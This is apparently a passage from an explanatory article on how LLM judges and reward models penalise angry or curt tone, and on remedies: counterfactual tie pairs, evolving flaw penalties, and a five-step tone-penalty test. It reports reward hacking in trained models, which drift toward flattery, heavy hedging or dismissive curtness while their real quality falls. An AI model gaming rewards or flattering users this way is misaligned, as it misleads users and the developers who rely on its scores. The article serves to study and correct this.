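CALM's altered answers give an idea of how often rewriting changes an answer's substance. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 compare them with the originals, and for almost every type of alteration, between 83% and 100% passed. A tone rewrite passed if both models found the substance and the final answer unchanged. If only 83% of a neutral rewriter's answers passed, it would change the substance of about one answer in six.

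The same check makes it less likely that CALM's tone penalty comes from damaged answers. After Subramanian removed the rewrites that failed the check, GPT-5.6 without reasoning still kept only 9% of its verdicts when the better answer was angry. Opus kept 43% when the better answer was sad, up from 42% before the removal. However, the two models that did the check tested the rewrites for substance but not clarity.

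A neutral rewriter may also correct an error the judge should have caught, or soften criticism until the warning is gone, turning "You lose 2 dollars on every sale" into "Margins may need some attention". Each comparison also requires generating two more answers, which can take more compute than the verdict. For a support chatbot, rewriting would remove the courtesy that the judge is supposed to grade.

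### Training on pairs that differ only in tone

A reward model can learn from counterfactual pairs, which consist of an answer and a copy with only the tone changed. The developer labels each pair a tie. If d is the score of the calm version minus that of the angry one, the Bradley-Terry loss for a tie is

loss = −½ ln sigmoid(d) − ½ ln sigmoid(−d).

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two versions get the same score (d = 0). It rises to 1.13 if the calm version scores 2 points higher, so training pushes the two scores together.

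A second kind of pair sets an angry version of the better answer against a calm version of the worse one and labels the better answer as the winner. These pairs train the reward model to keep rewarding quality, and they also weaken the courtesy shortcut. If the courteous answer used to win 70% of the training pairs, adding enough pairs in which the curt answer wins lowers that share to 50% and courtesy's learned advantage from 0.85 to ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. The developer has to write and check all these pairs, and the reward model may learn to disregard only the tones they contain.

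### Penalties for what the reward model gets wrong

Instead of repairing the reward model, a developer can correct its scores during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use

corrected reward = r − λ × (number of listed flaws in the answer),

with λ set to 0.5. Shapira and colleagues' correction for sycophancy has the same form, but here the list of flaws changes as training goes on. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for flaws that the reward model seems to reward. It can add one flaw to the list each time, provided it finds the flaw in answers to at least two prompts. A smaller model checks every new answer against the list, and flaws that no longer occur drop off it.

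Baldo and colleagues trained one model to act as a counsellor and another to write stories. With the reward model alone, the counsellor's reward kept rising, but its score on a separate 1-to-6 benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. With the penalties, the score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. Story writing showed the same pattern, and two other judges confirmed the result for counselling. The main drawback is that a judge has to check every answer the model writes during training.

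When the counsellor trained on whole conversations, the list of flaws came to include flattery ("Unearned reassurance and praise" and "Inflated praise of member insight") and heavy hedging around simple questions. None of the penalties concerned an angry or rude tone.

That isn't surprising, because the method looks only for flaws in answers that score above others to the same prompt. If a reward model marks down correct answers for sounding angry, those answers end up among the low-scoring ones, which the large model is instructed to leave alone. The method can therefore correct scores that are too high, but not ones that are too low. To find those, someone would also have to check the low-scoring answers for good ones.

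Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs of answers to its training data. One answer in each pair had none of the listed flaws, and the other had at least one. These weren't true counterfactual pairs, since the two answers could differ in many other ways. The counsellor's benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the flaws that appeared were new. Retraining on known flaws may therefore not be enough when a model keeps optimising against the reward model.

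### When a judge ignores contempt

One of the new flaws was excessive brevity. The retrained reward model apparently favoured closings such as "Night.", which the large model labelled dismissive or robotic. Many of the flaws in the added pairs were forms of padding and reassurance, so the retraining may have made the reward model favour curt answers too much.

A judge that ignored tone completely would give a correct answer the same grade whether or not it was contemptuous, so its grades would not discourage contempt. They could even encourage it if contemptuous answers have some other feature that the judge rewards. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are contemptuous and that they score 0.2 higher because they hedge less. By the formula for training on rewards, the contemptuous share would rise to about 2.2% with a β of 0.25 and to about 7% with a β of 0.1.

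A developer usually wants a judge that tolerates bluntness but not contempt. One way to get this is to reject any answer that insults the user, even if it is correct, and ignore tone in all the others. That requires a reliable measure of insults, which is harder to obtain than one of sentiment. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, 83% of the combinations of model, prompt and scale had an average error above half a point per sentence when rating toxicity, compared with 3% for sentiment. People also agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment. The scale matters too, since judges that used one from −3 to 3 overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average.

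### A test with the tone on the better answer

Anyone who relies on a model judge can measure its tone penalty directly, but the tone has to be on the better answer. On the worse answer, the penalty can look like good judgement. Lukassen and colleagues show this with made-up citations, which typed decision models distrust. A citation on the worse answer raised the median model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while the same kind of citation on the better answer lowered it to 41%.

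A short test has five steps:

1. Collect 200 questions from real use, each with two answers, and have someone who knows the subject decide which is better. In half of the pairs, the worse answer should contain a factual error.
2. Make two versions of each better answer, one that opens with a neutral sentence and one that opens with an angry sentence of the same length. Leave the rest of the answer unchanged, and direct the anger at the situation, not the user.
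3. Put the better answer first in half of the pairs, and keep the same order for both versions.
4. Ask the judge for two verdicts on each pair with the neutral sentence and one on each pair with the angry sentence.
5. Compare how often the better answer wins with each sentence.

Suppose the better answer wins 190 of 200 comparisons with the neutral sentence and 165 with the angry one, because 30 verdicts turned against it and 5 in its favour. The tone penalty is 25 / 200 = 12.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. If the judge changed only 4 verdicts between its two rounds with the neutral sentence, chance can't explain the 35 changes between the neutral and angry sentences.

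The pairs behind the 30 lost verdicts also matter. If both answers were correct in nearly all of them, tone mostly decides close calls. But if many of the winning answers contained an error, a calm tone is outweighing the facts in the judge's verdicts, and its grades need a reference answer or a human check.

The 600 verdicts would cost about $4.40 at the price Lukassen and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the most expensive of their 2026 judges, and about 2 cents with Jev, so repeating the test after adding a remedy is cheap. The number of wins with the neutral sentence then shows whether the remedy has made the judge worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

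Another 50 pairs can check whether the remedy has made the judge too insensitive to tone. Each pair has the same answer twice, once after a neutral sentence and once after a contemptuous one. A judge for a support chatbot should nearly always choose the neutral version. If it chooses the contemptuous one about half the time, the remedy has gone too far.
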